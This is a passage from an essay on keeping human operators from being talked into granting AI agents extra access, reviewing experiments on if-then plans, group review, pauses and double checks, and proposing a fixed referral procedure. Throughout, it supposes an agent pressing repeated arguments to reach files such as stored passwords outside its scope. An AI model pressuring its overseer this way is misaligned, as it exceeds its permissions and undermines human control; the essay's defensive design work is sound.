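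The plan to think worked less well under time pressure. In another of the experiments, 48 people in New York imagined commuting to a new job by a route that kept making them late, and rated how likely they were to change it on a seven-point scale. With no time limit, people who had planned to switch routes and people who had planned to think gave almost the same average rating, about 4.5. When people had only 5.5 seconds to answer, those who had planned to switch averaged 6.7 and those who had planned to think averaged 4.1. This evidence is weak because each group had only twelve people and the commute was imaginary, and the operator usually has more than 5.5 seconds. But it suggests that a plan for emergencies should name an action.

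Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, tested a more general plan that didn't specify what to think about: "If the situation looks unfavorable, then I will deliberate thoroughly!" In their first experiment, 83 people played a finance director who invested €10 million in one of a company's two divisions, heard how it had done, and then split another €8 million between the two divisions. People who had the plan and got bad news put less into their original choice than the other three groups combined (d = 0.59). However, the test of whether the plan made people more responsive to the news was far from significant (p = 0.57). Doerflinger and colleagues acknowledge that the plan may have made people more willing to change course whatever the news. An operator with this plan might likewise become more willing to drop her rule whatever the evidence.

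The other two experiments used a simplified poker game with real money. Players could see both their own cards and the computer's, and each shared card cost more to turn over than the last, so they did best to give up once they were likely to lose. In the first, 63 students planned either to deliberate or to decide quickly and spontaneously. Those who planned to deliberate matched their bets to the odds more closely, which could mean that their plan improved their betting or that the other plan made betting worse.

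The last experiment, with 102 university students and school pupils, added a group without a plan. The table shows how often a typical player would pay for the next card, calculated from the paper's coefficients.

| Plan | 20% chance of losing | 90% chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Decide quickly | 95% | 73% |
| None | 96% | 74% |
| Deliberate thoroughly | 95% | 65% |

The deliberators responded more to the odds than the players who had planned to decide quickly, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048). Doerflinger and colleagues don't report a test comparing the deliberators with the group without a plan, and their coefficients suggest that this difference would not be significant. Although the deliberators had planned to deliberate thoroughly, they took only 3.4 seconds per decision on average, compared with 3.2 seconds for players without a plan.

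Also, nobody had arranged the cards to make a bad hand look good, whereas the operator would be deliberating about a message from the agent requesting the access.

### Reviewing the evidence in a group

Groups often choose badly because they keep discussing what everybody knows instead of what each member alone knows. Thürmer, Wieber and Gollwitzer (2014) tested a plan to correct this in *A Self-regulation Perspective on Hidden-profile Problems*. In their first experiment, 51 students each played a member of a hiring panel. They read part of the information about three applicants, which made the wrong one look best, and then got the rest from a scripted discussion on a screen.

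Some had planned that when they took the decision sheet, they would go over the advantages of the applicants they didn't prefer. The others had the same advice, but without a cue for when to follow it. Of the planners, 48% (14 of 29) chose the best applicant, compared with 18% (4 of 22) of the others. The two groups had spent about the same time reading, so the planners seem to have made better use of the same facts.

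In the second experiment, 28 groups of three held real discussions about three such problems each. Groups with the plan got 5 of 42 decisions right, and the other groups got none. No group solved more than one problem, so 5 of 14 groups with the plan solved one, compared with 0 of 14 without it. An exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.04. In a pilot study where everyone had all the information, groups chose correctly 80% of the time, so the groups with the plan still fell far short of what was possible.

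One reason is that the groups mentioned only about half of the information they had between them, and a plan to review the discussion doesn't help with facts that nobody brought up. The operator would have to look in the home directory to find the passwords, because rereading the agent's four reasons wouldn't reveal them.

A review plan can also change the reviewer's point of view. In *Attenuating the Escalation of Commitment to a Faltering Project in Decision-Making Groups*, Wieber, Thürmer and Gollwitzer had groups act as city councillors deciding how much to spend on a new kindergarten. According to Doerflinger and colleagues, groups were less inclined to keep funding a failing project if they had planned to judge it as neutral observers with no responsibility for earlier decisions. Such a plan might help an operator who has granted one exception and is tempted to grant the next just to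 be consistent.

### When a pause helps the persuader

Thinking longer doesn't always make people more resistant. In *Social Value Orientation Moderates the Effects of Intuition versus Reflection* (Bieleke, Gollwitzer and colleagues, 2017), 154 students responded to offers in the ultimatum game, where refusing an offer leaves both players with nothing. Some planned to tell themselves "Use your brain!" if they started acting hastily, and others "Listen to your guts!" if they started pondering at length. When the offer was three points or fewer out of 20, the estimated acceptance rates were about 25% with the plan to reflect, 20% with no plan and 13% with the plan to follow their gut. Only the difference between the two plans was statistically significant, and it was barely so (p = 0.048).

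An enforced delay can have a larger effect. Grimm and Mengel (2011), cited by Bieleke and colleagues, found that players accepted fewer than 20% of low offers when they answered at once, but 60% to 80% after waiting around ten minutes. *Do self-talk phrases affect behavior in ultimatum games?* also reports that people accepted more unfair offers when they used phrases that prompted contemplation. In some other experiments, however, people who decided quickly accepted more.

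Accepting a low offer isn't a mistake in itself, because three points are better than none. But the players who refused gave up an immediate gain for a principle, and the operator does something similar when she refuses access and loses an evening. If a pause cools her annoyance with a pushy agent and leaves her thinking about the stalled build, she may be more likely to grant access. She may also start the pause half convinced. Nenkov and Gollwitzer (2012) proposed that when people deliberate after making a decision, they defend it by dwelling on the points in its favour.

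A pause is riskier still if the agent can keep talking. Suppose each new reason has a one-in-five chance of persuading the operator, regardless of the reasons before it. After five reasons, the chance that she has given in is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Real reasons aren't independent, and someone who has resisted four may be hard to move with a fifth. But the agent only has to succeed once, because after it has read a password, the operator can't reverse that.

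So a pause should end the conversation, and the operator should use it to examine something the agent didn't write. In the earlier calculation, a good check of the machine raised the chance that the skilled persuader's request was legitimate from 13% to 94%. Rereading the message would have left that chance at 13%.

### Whether a second person helps

Consulting a second person adds little protection if that person relies on the same source as the first. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared pairs with individuals who used an automated aid to monitor a simulated flight. The pairs were just as likely as the individuals to miss events that the aid failed to flag and to follow its advice when other instruments contradicted it.

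Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain medicines. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. The first nurse shared information that could influence the second in 92.5% of those cases, and the second nurse checked independently in only 1%. When a double check was required, errors were not significantly less likely if nurses did the check than if they did not (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21).

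This study was observational, so nurses may have skipped the check mostly when a dose looked simple. The interval is also consistent with a moderate benefit. Where double checks were optional, they were associated with fewer errors. The study included too few independent checks to show how well they work.

The operator's colleague could easily end up like the second nurse. If she forwards the agent's message with "Looks fine to me, can you confirm?", he starts from her conclusion and the agent's reasons, so he isn't the independent reader the earlier calculation assumed. He should examine the machine before reading anything the agent wrote. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with a persuasive AI system, although the EU AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches follows a similar idea.

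### A full plan for the operator

The plan below gives the operator a fixed action and leaves the deliberation to a colleague whom the agent isn't arguing with. It assumes that, before the job starts, the operator's employer has listed the folders the agent may read and change, and that a duty engineer in the security team can answer quickly.

- Cue and response: If approving something would let the agent reach anything outside the written scope, whatever the reason, then I will send the standard reply and refer it.
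- Standard reply: "This is outside the written scope, so I have referred it. Please continue with any work that doesn't need it."
- Referral: I will send the duty engineer the name of the machine, the access requested and the file the agent says it needs, without the agent's arguments.
- Emergency: If the agent reports damage in progress, then I will open the list of running jobs myself and ring the duty engineer.
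- Rehearsal: I will repeat both if-then sentences three times before my first shift and practise them every month on test requests, some of them safe.
- Revision: I will propose changes at the monthly review, and never while a request is open.

The cue depends on what the access would do, so it covers a link to the home directory, a copied settings file and a permissions file that opens too much. It doesn't require her to recognise manipulation, which most people in the Paris experiment failed to flag. The experiments on missed words and websites support a broad cue, but only if she can spot it easily, so the permission system should show her where a link really leads. That requirement and the choice of written scope for the cue are both judgements. The sorting experiment by Bieleke and colleagues suggests that she will refer some harmless lookalikes to the engineer, which matters little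 if the engineer answers within minutes.

Henderson and colleagues' result under time pressure is the best support for a fixed response. No experiment has tested whether a standard reply stops an AI system from arguing, and the system may well answer with a new reason. If it does, the overseer can add any new facts to the referral without discussing them with the system. It would be safer still if the system held back further messages about the request until the engineer had decided.

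The engineer can use a plan of his own: "If I am about to record my decision, then I will go over the case for the other answer." This is adapted from Thürmer and colleagues, whose planners reviewed the options they didn't prefer when making a choice. The plan applies equally to approvals and refusals, so it shouldn't push him towards either. He will have inspected the machine by then, so he can review more than the agent's message. Leaving out the agent's arguments is a judgement, based on the weakness of double checks when the checker has been influenced. An argument sometimes contains a fact he needs, so the referral names the file. If he receives forty referrals a day, he may begin to approve them as automatically as the operator might have done.

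Nobody has tested the emergency route. It consists of specific actions because a plan to think worked poorly when people had only seconds to answer. It includes having the overseer check the job list because planners may overlook options their plan doesn't mention. The route suits the backup example but not the hospital ward. On the ward, the employer should include emergency calls to the doctor in the written scope so that the agent doesn't need an exception.

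The advice on rehearsal is better supported. Rehearsed plans had larger average effects in the meta-analysis of 642 tests, though this evidence comes mostly from comparing different studies. The monthly schedule is a judgement based on how quickly the effects of scam warnings faded. The practice includes safe requests so that she doesn't learn to treat every request as an attack.

The ban on revising the plan during a live request comes from Holton's and Schelling's arguments, and no experiment has tested it. The monthly review has some indirect evidence to support it. The people who write the scope may defend it because they wrote it. They could borrow the plan from the kindergarten experiment and judge the scope as if someone else had written it. Their review should include a sample of refusals. If the engineer keeps approving the same kind of request after checking the machine, they should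 add that kind of request to the scope for the next job.
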